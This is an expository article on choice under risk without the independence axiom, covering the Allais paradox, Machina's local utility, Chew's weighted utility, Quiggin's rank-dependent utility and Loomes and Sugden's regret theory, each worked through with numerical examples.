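# Choice under risk without the independence axiom: rank-dependent utility, weighted utility, regret theory and Machina's analysis

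## The independence axiom and the Allais choices

The theory of choice under risk is about how people choose, or ought to choose, among lotteries. A lottery is a list of prizes with known probabilities that sum to one, such as a 10% chance of $500 and a 90% chance of nothing. Economists' standard account, expected utility theory, rests on a few assumptions about preference. One of them, the independence axiom, conflicts with choices that many people make when asked. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known examples in the early 1950s. Around 1982 several economists published theories that allow these choices while keeping much of expected utility: Mark Machina's local utility analysis, Soo Hong Chew's weighted utility, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory.

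### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility revised an older theory, held by seventeenth-century mathematicians such as Pascal and Fermat, that a gamble is worth its expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that makes this look absurd. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give up more than a moderate sum to play. In 1738 Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice a gain of $1,000, and that people average the worth of the prizes (their utility) instead of the dollars. Machina calculates in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that the game is then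 worth about $9 to a person with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function.

In symbols, a lottery that gives prizes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the value

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and a person chooses the lottery with the higher V. The shape of u carries the attitude to risk. If u(x) is the square root of x, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25 for sure, so this person would turn the gamble down for anything above $25. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are free, as they are for temperature, which is why the calculations below can set u(0) = 0.

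Bernoulli's formula won few friends among modern economists until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from axioms about preference. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, lists the axioms in what is now a common form:

- Ordering. A person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive: whoever likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
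- Continuity. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If a person prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves that preference unchanged.

Ordering and continuity guarantee only that each lottery's worth can be represented by a number. Independence requires that number to be a sum of probabilities times utilities, so most of the theory's testable content comes from independence.

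Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace its first published statements to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950. The original derivation assumed independence implicitly by mixing classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, which makes sense only if replacing one member of a class with another never changes how good the mixture is. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion in 1952.

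The usual argument for the axiom uses a biased coin. A person chooses between lotteries A and B before the toss, then receives the chosen lottery if the coin lands heads and lottery C if it lands tails. The choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so it seems only rational to choose as if there were no coin. A left shoe is worth more to someone who owns a right shoe because one person can have both. Nobody gets both the heads prize and the tails prize, so C should not make A more or less attractive. The economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over the axiom, came to accept it because of this point about mutually exclusive outcomes.

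Expected utility also respects stochastic dominance if u rises with money. One lottery dominates another if, for every prize level, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that much or more, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $100 and a one-third chance of $20 dominates one with an even chance of the same two prizes. Almost everyone in this literature, including most critics of independence, wants a theory in which people prefer the dominating lottery.

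### Two pairs of choices

Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, stated the prizes in francs, but later writers use dollars. A person first chooses between

- $1 million for sure, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;

and then between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

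Allais expected many people to take the sure million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. Under expected utility this is impossible. With u(0) = 0, taking the sure million means that

u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M), or 0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M).

Taking the gamble in the second choice means that 0.10u(5M) > 0.11u(1M), the reverse of the inequality implied by the first choice. If the utility of $1 million is set to 1, the first choice requires u(5M) to be below 1.1 and the second requires it to be above 1.1, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

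The link with independence is easier to see if one imagines drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice, riskier | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. The remaining tickets give an 11% chance of facing the same decision in both choices, between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The choices differ only in what the first 89 tickets pay, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The common consequence effect is a switch from the safer to the riskier option when a shared payoff like this gets worse.

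Seventeen of 29 subjects made the pair of choices Allais predicted in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites. Later experiments complicate the picture, as the section on experiments explains. Leonard Savage, the statistician who had built his own axioms for expected utility, also made these choices but later decided that they were a mistake. Machina reviews three studies in which researchers showed subjects written arguments for and against the expected utility position and found no predominant swing towards it, so the paradox can't be dismissed as a slip of attention that everyone would correct as Savage did. Kenneth MacCrimmon, who ran one of the three studies, saw conformity with independence rise from about 60% to 75% after interviews. But MacCrimmon favoured the axioms, and Slovic and Tversky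 suspected that this had influenced the subjects.

There is also a case for switching. The coin argument assumes that what would have happened on tails doesn't affect how a person feels about the outcomes on heads. Yet, as the economist David Bell remarked, $10,000 may please a person much more as the top prize of a lottery than as the lowest one. Someone who has just missed an 89% chance of a million may badly want to avoid ending with nothing as well, whereas someone who expected nothing may mind that outcome less. This is at least a plausible explanation of why people switch, though whether it makes the Allais choices rational is a separate dispute.

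Allais's paper also contains the idea behind a second pattern, the common ratio effect. In Starmer's version, a person chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. Many people choose the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000. The first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). The second requires 0.25u(3,000) < 0.20u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) < 0.80u(4,000), which contradicts the first. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered subjects these choices with prizes in Israeli pounds, 80% preferred the sure 3,000 and 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000.

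### The probability triangle

A diagram that Marschak used in 1950, and that Machina made popular in the 1980s, shows both patterns. Each lottery over three fixed prizes, say $0, $1 million and $5 million, is a point in a right-angled triangle. The horizontal axis measures the probability of the worst prize, the vertical axis measures the probability of the best, and the remaining probability is that of the middle prize. The bottom left corner is therefore $1 million for sure, the top corner $5 million for sure, and the bottom right corner $0 for sure. A move up or to the left shifts probability to a better prize, so it leads to a lottery that dominates the original.

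An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. The curves slope upwards because a higher chance of $5 million must make up for a higher chance of nothing. The steeper the curve, the more compensation the person demands, and so the more risk averse they are.

Under independence the curves must be straight and parallel. Take two equally good lotteries A and B. Every mixture of the two lies on the straight line between them. Mixing A with some B must be exactly as good as mixing B with the same share of B, which is just B. So the whole line from A to B is one indifference curve. Now mix A and B, in equal proportion, with any third lottery C. On the diagram this pulls both points towards C by the same fraction of the distance, and the line between them gets shorter but keeps its direction. By independence its two ends are still equally good, so the indifference curve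 there has the same slope as the first. The algebra agrees: setting V constant gives every curve the slope

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)],

which contains no probabilities and so cannot vary across the triangle.

Each Allais lottery can be plotted as a point, with the probability of nothing as the first coordinate and the probability of $5 million as the second. In the first choice, the sure million is at (0, 0) and the gamble is at (0.01, 0.10). In the second, the safer option is at (0.89, 0) and the riskier one is at (0.90, 0.10). In both choices, the line from the safer option to the riskier one has a slope of 10. A person whose indifference curves are steeper than 10 takes the safer option both times, and a person with flatter curves takes the riskier option both times. To choose as Allais expected, a person needs curves steeper than 10 near the bottom left corner and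 flatter than 10 near the bottom right.

The common ratio choices support the same conclusion. With prizes of $0, $3,000 and $4,000, the steps from the safer to the riskier lottery both have a slope of 4, and the second lies much nearer the bottom right corner. Any theory that values lotteries one at a time therefore needs relatively flat curves in that corner to produce both patterns. But all four Allais lotteries lie within a tenth of the triangle's height from its bottom edge, so they don't constrain the curves near the top.

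### Weighting each probability separately

The first repair that comes to mind is to treat probabilities as Bernoulli treated money. Perhaps a 1% chance of ending with nothing feels like more than 1%. The idea goes back at least to work by Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta in 1948 and Ward Edwards in the 1950s. One replaces each probability p by w(p), where w is a probability weighting function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, so that

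V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ).

This can produce the Allais choices with ease. Let w(p) = p², and again put u(1M) at 1. The sure million is worth 1, and the gamble against it is worth 0.01u(5M) + 0.7921, so the person takes the million as long as u(5M) is below 20.79. In the second choice 0.0121 stands against 0.01u(5M), so the person gambles as long as u(5M) is above 1.21. That leaves a very wide range in which both hold. (Squaring does not produce the common ratio effect, since 0.80² is to 1 as 0.20² is to 0.25². Weights of, say, 0.60 for 80%, 0.29 for 25% and 0.26 for 20% do produce it, even with u(x) = x.)

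The problem appears even in a much simpler choice, between $100 for sure and an even chance of $100 or $101. The gamble cannot pay less than $100 and may pay more. But with w(p) = p² and u(x) = x, the sure $100 is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. The person turns down a free chance of an extra dollar because the weights on the gamble's two outcomes add up to only one half.

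Choosing a better w does not help, for a general reason that Wakker (1989) gives in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*. Unless w(p) = p, a weighting function of any ordinary shape has two probabilities whose separate weights do not add up to the weight of their sum. Suppose the sum has the greater weight, as with squaring. Take a lottery with two prizes at those probabilities and lower the better prize towards the other. The lottery's value falls gradually until the prizes are equal, then jumps up because they merge into one prize with the combined probability. With squaring, an even chance of $100 or $100.01 is worth about 50, and taking away the extra cent raises the value to 100. If the separate weights add up to more than the weight of the sum, raising the worse prize until it equals the better one makes the value drop. Only w(p) = p avoids both faults,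 and it gives expected utility again. Starmer credits Peter Fishburn with first noting the problem, in 1978, and reports that most theorists came to regard it as fatal.

Kahneman and Tversky knew of this problem when they published prospect theory in 1979. Their theory weights each probability separately, giving small probabilities more weight than their size and large ones less. It also measures prizes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's current wealth, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky tried to limit violations of dominance in two ways. First, if a lottery was certain to pay at least $100, they counted the $100 as sure and weighted only the chance of more, which removes the violation in the example above. Second, they added an editing step before the valuation, in which people simplify the options and discard any they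 can see are dominated.

Neither measure fixes the underlying problem, which returns when a chance of nothing is added. Let Q be a 40% chance of $101, a 40% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing, and let R be an 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing. Q dominates R. With squared weights, which are not Kahneman and Tversky's own but simplify the arithmetic, Q is worth 32.16 and R is worth 64. A person who notices the dominance rejects R and takes Q, but someone who misses it, as may easily happen with longer lists of prizes, takes R.

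Even a person who always notices dominance can make intransitive choices. Let S be a 60% chance of $140, which has a value of 50.4. S neither dominates nor is dominated by Q or R, so editing does not affect choices involving S, and the person chooses the option with the higher value. They choose R over S because 64 exceeds 50.4, and S over Q because 50.4 exceeds 32.16, yet they choose Q over R because of the editing.

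Quiggin called this an "undesirable result", and most economists would have agreed. Rank-dependent utility was in part an attempt to weight probabilities without producing cyclic preferences or needing an editing stage. Machina and Chew also kept transitivity and dominance, but looked for other ways to alter the indifference curves. Loomes and Sugden were more willing to give up transitivity, and made the value of an option depend on the one rejected.

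## Machina, Chew and Quiggin: theories that give each lottery its own value

Machina, Chew and Quiggin all noticed early in their careers that weighting each probability separately violates stochastic dominance. In 1977 the economist Jagdish Handa published a theory of that kind in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Many readers sent corrections, but the journal printed only Fishburn's. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that Machina, then a graduate student at MIT, sent one, as did Quiggin himself, then a civil servant in Canberra writing an honours thesis. Chew had pointed out the same fault to Kahneman while taking Kahneman's course, according to Wakker (2025) in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*. Each of the three later proposed a theory that gives every lottery its own value, which keeps preferences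 transitive, and that respects dominance under mild conditions.

### Local utility

By the late 1970s many defenders of expected utility conceded that people violate independence, but they doubted that any rival theory could be as useful. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) set out to show that the basic concepts and results of expected utility do not depend on the axiom. Besides ordering, he assumed only that preferences are smooth, meaning that a lottery's value changes without jumps or kinks as the probabilities change.

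The idea comes from calculus, where a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Smooth indifference curves are likewise nearly straight and parallel close to any one lottery, as they are everywhere under expected utility. So for small changes around a given lottery, the person chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, using a utility function specific to that lottery, called the local utility function. The local utility of a prize is the rate at which the lottery's value rises with the probability of that prize. The local utility function may differ from one lottery to the next unless independence holds, in which case it is the same everywhere.

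Much of the standard theory then carries over. A person is risk averse if they dislike any change that spreads a lottery's prizes further apart while keeping the average the same. Under expected utility, this means that u is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Machina proved that, without independence, a person is risk averse everywhere if and only if every local utility function is concave. To see why concavity is enough, suppose we move in a straight line, by many tiny steps, from one lottery to a more spread-out one with the same average. Each step spreads the prizes slightly, which makes a person worse off if their local utility function at that point is concave. These losses add up to the difference in value between the two lotteries. The same method shows that a person prefers dominating lotteries if every local utility function rises with money. However,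 one has to check a family of functions instead of one, and Wakker writes that local utility functions have proved intractable.

Smoothness alone allows violations of independence in any direction. Machina therefore added Hypothesis II, the assumption that if one lottery dominates another, the local utility function at the dominating lottery is at least as concave. More concavity means steeper indifference curves, so the curves fan out, growing steeper towards the better lotteries at the top left of the triangle. In *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, Machina (1985) reports that Hypothesis II is equivalent to a general form of the common consequence effect and implies the common ratio effect. It also explains an oddity in the measurement of utility. Researchers can infer a person's utility function from the sure amounts they accept in place of gambles.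 Under expected utility, the probabilities in the gambles should not affect the result, but Karmarkar found in 1974 that gambles with a higher chance of the better prize gave higher utility curves. The evidence was weak, since there were only four subjects and the pattern was clear in three of them.

The simplest formula that is not linear in the probabilities is quadratic:

V = E[R] + ½(E[S])².

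Here R and S each assign a number to every prize, and E is the probability-weighted average. For $0, $1 million and $5 million, let R be 0, 0.85 and 1, and let S be 0, 1 and 1, so E[S] is the chance of winning anything. In the first Allais choice, the sure million is worth 0.85 + ½ = 1.350, and the gamble is worth 0.8565 + ½(0.99)² = 1.347. In the second, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0935 + ½(0.11)² = 0.0996, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10 + ½(0.10)² = 0.105. The person therefore takes the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

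The local utility function for this formula is R(x) + S(x)E[S]. At the sure million, it gives prizes of $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1.85 and 2. At the 11% chance of a million, it gives them 0, 0.96 and 1.11. Going from $1 million to $5 million raises utility by 0.15 at both lotteries, but going from $1 million to nothing lowers it almost twice as much at the sure million as at the 11% chance. The indifference curves therefore have a slope of 12.3 at the sure million and 6.4 at the 11% chance, while the line joining the two options in each Allais pair has a slope of 10.

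Hypothesis II also applies to Kenneth Arrow's question of how a person trades off the probability of a loss, such as a nuclear accident, against its size. Under expected utility, the cut in probability that makes up for a slightly larger loss is proportional to the probability itself. Under Hypothesis II, it rises less than proportionately.

### Weighted utility

Machina's framework fits a great many formulas. Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed a particular one in a 1979 working paper, and Chew published axioms for it in 1983. It has two functions on the prizes, a utility u and a positive weight g:

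V = [p₁g(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)].

This is still an average of utilities, but a prize with a higher g gets a weight greater than its probability. If g is the same for every prize, it cancels and the formula reduces to expected utility.

Let u be 0, 0.8 and 1 for $0, $1 million and $5 million. An expected utility maximiser with this u chooses the riskier option both times, since 0.812 exceeds 0.8 and 0.10 exceeds 0.088. Now let g be 4 for $0 and 1 for the other prizes. The sure million is still worth 0.800, but the gamble against it is worth 0.812/1.03 = 0.788. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.088/3.67 = 0.0240 and the riskier one 0.10/3.70 = 0.0270, so the person makes the Allais choices. In the first choice, a 1% chance of $0 takes up 3.9% of the total weight. In the second, raising the chance of $0 from 89% to 90% raises its share only from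 97.0% to 97.3%, because $0 already has most of the weight.

Weak independence replaces the independence axiom. Suppose two lotteries A and B are equally good. Under full independence, they remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with any third lottery C. Under weak independence, A and B may need different shares for the two mixtures to be equally good, but those shares do not depend on C. In the example, a 16/17 chance of $5 million is as good as a sure million. A 50% chance of the sure million and a 50% chance of C is then as good as a 46% chance of the gamble and a 54% chance of C, whatever C is. Starmer doubts that weak independence has much intuitive appeal and suspects that theorists assumed it because it leads to a simple formula.

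Betweenness follows from weak independence and is easier to defend. It requires that a probability mixture of two lotteries never rank above both or below both. If A and B are equally good, so is every mixture of them, which makes the indifference curve through A and B the straight line between them. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel 1986), which credits the axiom to Chew, studies what follows from betweenness without the rest of weak independence. Dekel finds the axiom appealing as a rule of rational choice, and it is useful in game theory. In many games the only equilibrium requires players to randomise among their options, but a player who strictly dislikes mixtures would rather settle on one option. Someone who instead prefers a coin toss between A and B to either of them would want to toss again after the coin came up A.

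Betweenness makes each indifference curve straight but doesn't restrict how the slopes of different curves are related. Under weighted utility, as Chew and Epstein (1989) explain in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, all the curves are rays from a single point. With the numbers above, the curve with value V has slope 4 + 15V, and the rays meet well below the triangle and a little to its left, so they fan out.

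Some choices of g violate dominance. If g were 4 for $1 million and 1 for the other two prizes, a 10% chance of $1 million would be worth 0.246 and a 10% chance of $5 million only 0.10. The theory needs restrictions that rule out such cases. Wakker objects more generally that the new function applies to prizes, whereas people's willingness to take risks varies mainly with the probabilities. Quiggin's theory applies its new function to probabilities.

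### Rank-dependent utility

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, kept the idea of weighting probabilities but let a prize's weight depend on its rank among the others. In one of his examples, a worker's yearly income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year, which is the same as the chance of earning exactly $20,439.72. If an event's weight depends only on its probability, both events must get the same weight, but the worker may well give more weight to the job than to one unremarkable salary among thousands.

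Quiggin's solution was to apply the weighting function to the chance of doing at least so well. The decision weight of a prize is

w(chance of that prize or better) − w(chance of something better),

and a lottery's value is the sum of the utilities multiplied by these weights. The weights always add up to 1, since everything cancels except w(1) − w(0).

To see why this respects dominance, build up the value from the bottom. The person is sure of at least the worst prize. Each step up to the next prize then adds the gain in utility, multiplied by w of the chance of getting that far. With u again 0, 0.8 and 1, this gives

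V = 0.8 × w(chance of $1 million or more) + 0.2 × w(chance of $5 million).

A dominating lottery is at least as likely as the other lottery to reach every prize level and more likely to reach some level, so its value is higher as long as w and u are increasing. Squaring the probabilities now works in the cases where it failed before. An even chance of $100 or $101 is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 100.25, more than a sure $100. The lottery Q of the previous section is worth 64.16 and R is worth 64, so the person ranks Q above R without any editing, and the cycle disappears.

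Squaring also produces the Allais choices. In the first choice, the gamble's weights are 0.01 for $5 million, 0.9701 for $1 million and 0.0199 for nothing, so its value is 0.786, against 0.800 for the sure million. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.0121 × 0.8 = 0.0097 and the riskier one 0.0100. Again, the weight of a 1% chance depends on its position in the ranking. It is 1.99% at the bottom, where the 1% separates a sure win from a nearly sure one, but only 0.21% between a 10% and an 11% chance of winning.

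Economists call a weighting function like the square pessimistic, because it gives the worse of two equally likely prizes more than half the weight. Pessimism can make people risk averse even if they value every dollar equally. With u(x) = x and squared probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25, as it was for the expected utility maximiser with a square-root utility function. The theory therefore separates how much people value extra money from how they feel about chances, while expected utility has to express both through u.

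Quiggin preferred a function shaped like an inverted S, which rises steeply near 0, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again near 1. With this function, people give extra weight to small chances of both the best and the worst prizes, which helps explain why the same person may buy lottery tickets and insurance. The weights that produced the common ratio effect in the previous section fit this shape, and they produce the effect here too, because a lottery with a single winning prize has the same value under either way of weighting.

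Quiggin's original theory also required w(½) = ½, which rules out squaring. The requirement came from his axioms, which included a version of independence that applied only to 50–50 mixtures and treated their better and worse halves alike. Later versions dropped it, and Starmer finds little evidence that the weighting curve crosses the line w(p) = p at one half. The theory can produce the Allais choices with or without the requirement. For example, weights of 0.15 for 10%, 0.16 for 11% and 0.95 for 99% are compatible with w(½) = ½. They give the first gamble a value of 0.79, against 0.80 for its alternative, and the second a value of 0.15, against 0.128.

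Later versions use an axiom called comonotonic independence. Under this axiom, changing a payoff that two options share leaves the preference between them unchanged, provided that the change does not alter the ranking of the outcomes. In the example of the 100 tickets, ticket 100 ranks below the 89 shared tickets in the riskier option of the first choice, but above them in the safer option of the second. The ranking has changed, so the person may switch. If the 89 tickets instead paid $5 million and this was raised to $10 million, they would be at the top in every option before and after, and a switch would contradict the theory.

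Quiggin acknowledges that the 1982 derivation was wrong because its dominance axiom was too weak to guarantee that w always rises, or even stays below 1. Quiggin and Wakker (1994) repaired the proof in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* by modifying the axioms slightly. By then several others, including Allais and Menahem Yaari, had found the same formula independently, and Chew pointed out that Quiggin had been first. Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weights in their cumulative prospect theory of 1992, applying them separately to gains and losses, which removed the violations of dominance in the 1979 version.

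Rank-dependent utility and weighted utility overlap only in expected utility, as Chew and Epstein note. Under rank-dependent utility with squared weights, for example, a sure million is as good as an 89.4% chance of $5 million, since both have a value of 0.8. An even mixture of the two has a value of only 0.758, so betweenness fails. Rank-dependent utility also doesn't satisfy Hypothesis II in general. The table gives the slope of the indifference curves at three lotteries in the numerical examples above. A higher slope means more caution.

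| Chance of $0 | Chance of $5M | Quadratic form | Weighted utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 12.3 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 90% | 12.0 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

At the first two lotteries, which are the riskier Allais options, all three theories make the person much more cautious in the first choice than in the second. At the third lottery, near the top of the triangle, the person is still cautious under the first two theories but hardly cautious under rank-dependent utility with squared weights. The Allais choices do not constrain the indifference curves there, so we cannot use them to choose between the theories.

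### Plans and later choices

All three theories face an older objection about choices made in stages, a version of which Howard Raiffa raised in the 1960s. Suppose a person first draws one of 100 tickets. Tickets 1–89 pay nothing, and tickets 90–100 give a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, this is the second Allais choice, so the person plans to gamble. But if they draw one of the last 11 tickets, they abandon the plan, because with the numbers used above for weighted utility, the sure million is worth 0.8 and the gamble 0.714.

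Changing the numbers only changes which plan the person breaks. With squared rank-dependent weights, the gamble is worth 0.826 at the later stage, so the person gambles as planned. But if the 89 tickets pay $1 million instead, the person plans to take the safe option and then gambles. The decision after the draw is the same in both cases but the plans differ, so a person who considers only the outcomes still possible must break one of them.

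This could cost them money. In the weighted utility example, the person would pay a small fee before the draw to exchange the safe option for the gamble. If they then drew one of the last 11 tickets, they would pay another fee to change back, and would have their original option less two fees. If they drew one of the other tickets, they would have paid the first fee for nothing.

Machina argued early on that people who violate independence need not be led into such losses. If their preferences are transitive and respect dominance, no sequence of choices can leave them with a dominated lottery. He is right if they judge every choice by its effect on the lottery as a whole. The objection depends on the assumption that they instead ignore the 89 tickets after the draw. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, calls this assumption consequentialism, meaning that a person at some point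 in a decision tree ignores how they got there.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejected the assumption that people should evaluate their remaining options from scratch once a risk has passed. On his view, a risk that someone has already borne still matters. A person who came through an 89% risk of getting nothing should continue to compare an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, as they did before the draw, and so should carry out their plan. Evaluating the remaining options from scratch treats the outcomes on different tickets as independent of one another, which someone who violates independence denies. Similarly, what a person wants for dinner may reasonably depend on what they had for lunch.

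The reply shows that violating independence need not lead to broken plans, but it is less clear that people behave as the reply requires. Someone holding one of the 11 tickets may well consider only the sure million. The reply also makes choices harder to predict. Two people with the same preferences and options may choose differently because they faced different risks in the past, and Machina's principle sets no obvious limit on how far back those risks may lie.

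## Regret theory: value that depends on the rejected option

In regret theory, a lottery's value depends on the option rejected for it, because people dislike finding out that another choice would have paid more and take this into account when they choose. Loomes and Sugden, then at the University of Newcastle, published the theory in 1982. Sugden (2015), in *The history of ‘Regret Theory’*, recalls that Loomes asked during a tea break why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality, and that Sugden could offer no real justification.

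Bell and Fishburn independently reached very similar theories in the same year. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell (1982) suggested that expected utility seems to fail because money alone does not fully describe an outcome, and that people may give up some money to avoid regret. Fishburn's theory has the same mathematical form as regret theory but compares lotteries rather than acts. An act assigns a prize to each state of the world, such as each ticket that someone might draw. Two acts can offer the same chances of the same prizes and still differ, because the prizes fall on different tickets.

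### Comparing prizes state by state

Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, described the comparison with a single function. Let v(x, y) be the net advantage of getting x and missing y. If one act pays x₁, …, xₙ in states with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the other pays y₁, …, yₙ, the person chooses the first when

p₁v(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙv(xₙ, yₙ) > 0.

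An advantage for one act is an equal disadvantage for the other, so v(x, y) = −v(y, x). States in which both acts give the same outcome therefore add zero to the sum. If v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the sum is the difference between the two acts' expected utilities, and the theory reduces to expected utility theory.

The new predictions come from regret aversion, the assumption that v(x, z) exceeds v(x, y) + v(y, z) when x, y and z run from best to worst. One large gap therefore counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up. In the 1982 version, v(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the utility of a prize a person receives without choosing it, and Q is a convex function that magnifies large differences.

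For the Allais choices, let v(5M, 1M) = 1, v(1M, 0) = 11 and v(5M, 0) = 13. In the first choice, the gamble has a 10% chance of paying 5M instead of the sure 1M, which counts 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 in its favor, and a 1% chance of paying nothing, which counts 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 against it. The person therefore takes the sure million.

In the second choice it matters how the draw works. Suppose each option has its own draw:

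| Result | Chance | Better option | Gap | Chance × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 1.1% | Riskier | 1 | 0.011 |
| Only the riskier wins | 8.9% | Riskier | 13 | 1.157 |
| Only the safer wins | 9.9% | Safer | 11 | 1.089 |
| Neither wins | 80.1% | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The riskier option has the higher total, 1.168 against 1.089, so the person switches as Allais expected. Without regret aversion, v(5M, 0) would be 12, the riskier option's total would fall to 1.079, and the person would not switch.

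Suppose that one draw settles both options, as in the earlier table of 100 tickets. The 89 shared tickets do not affect the comparison, which is again 0.10 against 0.11, so the person takes the safer option in both choices. The common ratio effect depends on the draw in the same way. None of the theories in the previous section allows for this, because the lotteries are the same whichever way the draw is done.

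With separate draws, regret theory is closely related to weighted utility. If v(x, y) = g(x)g(y)[u(x) − u(y)], the sum over all pairs of prizes is positive exactly when the first lottery has the higher weighted utility. The numbers used earlier for weighted utility give v(5M, 1M) = 0.2, v(1M, 0) = 3.2 and v(5M, 0) = 4. Since 4 exceeds 0.2 + 3.2 = 3.4, that person is also regret averse. With only three prizes, any v that favours better prizes has this form for some u and g, so the indifference curves in the triangle are again rays from a single point. With four or more prizes, v need not have this form, and preferences can then be intransitive even between lotteries with separate draws.

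### Cycles and preference reversal

When one draw settles everything, three prizes are enough for a cycle. Let the three states be equally likely:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5M | $1M | $0 |
| B | $1M | $0 | $5M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $1M |

Act A beats B by 1 in the first state and by 11 in the second, but B beats A by 13 in the third, so the person prefers B to A. By the same arithmetic, they prefer C to B and A to C. Yet all three acts give a one-third chance of each prize, so a person who follows any of the earlier theories is indifferent between them.

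The person's preferences also violate stochastic dominance. Adding a dollar to each of A's prizes makes A dominate B, but the dollar is too small to reverse the preference for B. But they would not choose an act that pays less than the alternative in every state.

Loomes and Sugden used such cycles to explain preference reversal, which psychologists had found in the early 1970s. Many people choose a good chance of a modest prize over a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher money value on the small chance. Bleichrodt gave an example with a sure £4 and two bets on a draw from 100 tickets. The first bet pays £18 on tickets 1–30, and the second pays £8 on tickets 1–60.

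Suppose £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 5, 8 and 15 (with 0 for nothing), and that v is the square of the utility difference when the first prize is the better one. Then:

- The £8 bet beats the £18 bet. It is ahead by 8² on 30 tickets and behind by 7² on another 30, which is 19.2 against 14.7.
- The £18 bet beats the sure £4, by 0.3 × 10² = 30 to 0.7 × 5² = 17.5.
- The sure £4 beats the £8 bet, by 0.4 × 5² = 10 to 0.6 × 3² = 5.4.

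This person prices the £18 bet above £4 and the £8 bet below £4, yet chooses the £8 bet over the £18 bet. The £18 prize exceeds £4 by more than it exceeds £8, and regret aversion gives that larger gap disproportionate weight.

### Do people make the predicted cycles?

Preference reversal is weak evidence for this account because it has other explanations. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) lists several: people may respond differently when they choose than when they set prices, and the method used to obtain prices, or the practice of paying for one randomly selected answer, may distort those prices. A cycle among three straight choices avoids the problems with pricing. According to Humphrey, experiments by the same three economists in 1989 and 1991 found significant violations of transitivity consistent with regret theory. In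 the 1991 experiment, about 20% of response patterns were cycles, and the predicted cycle was more common than its opposite.

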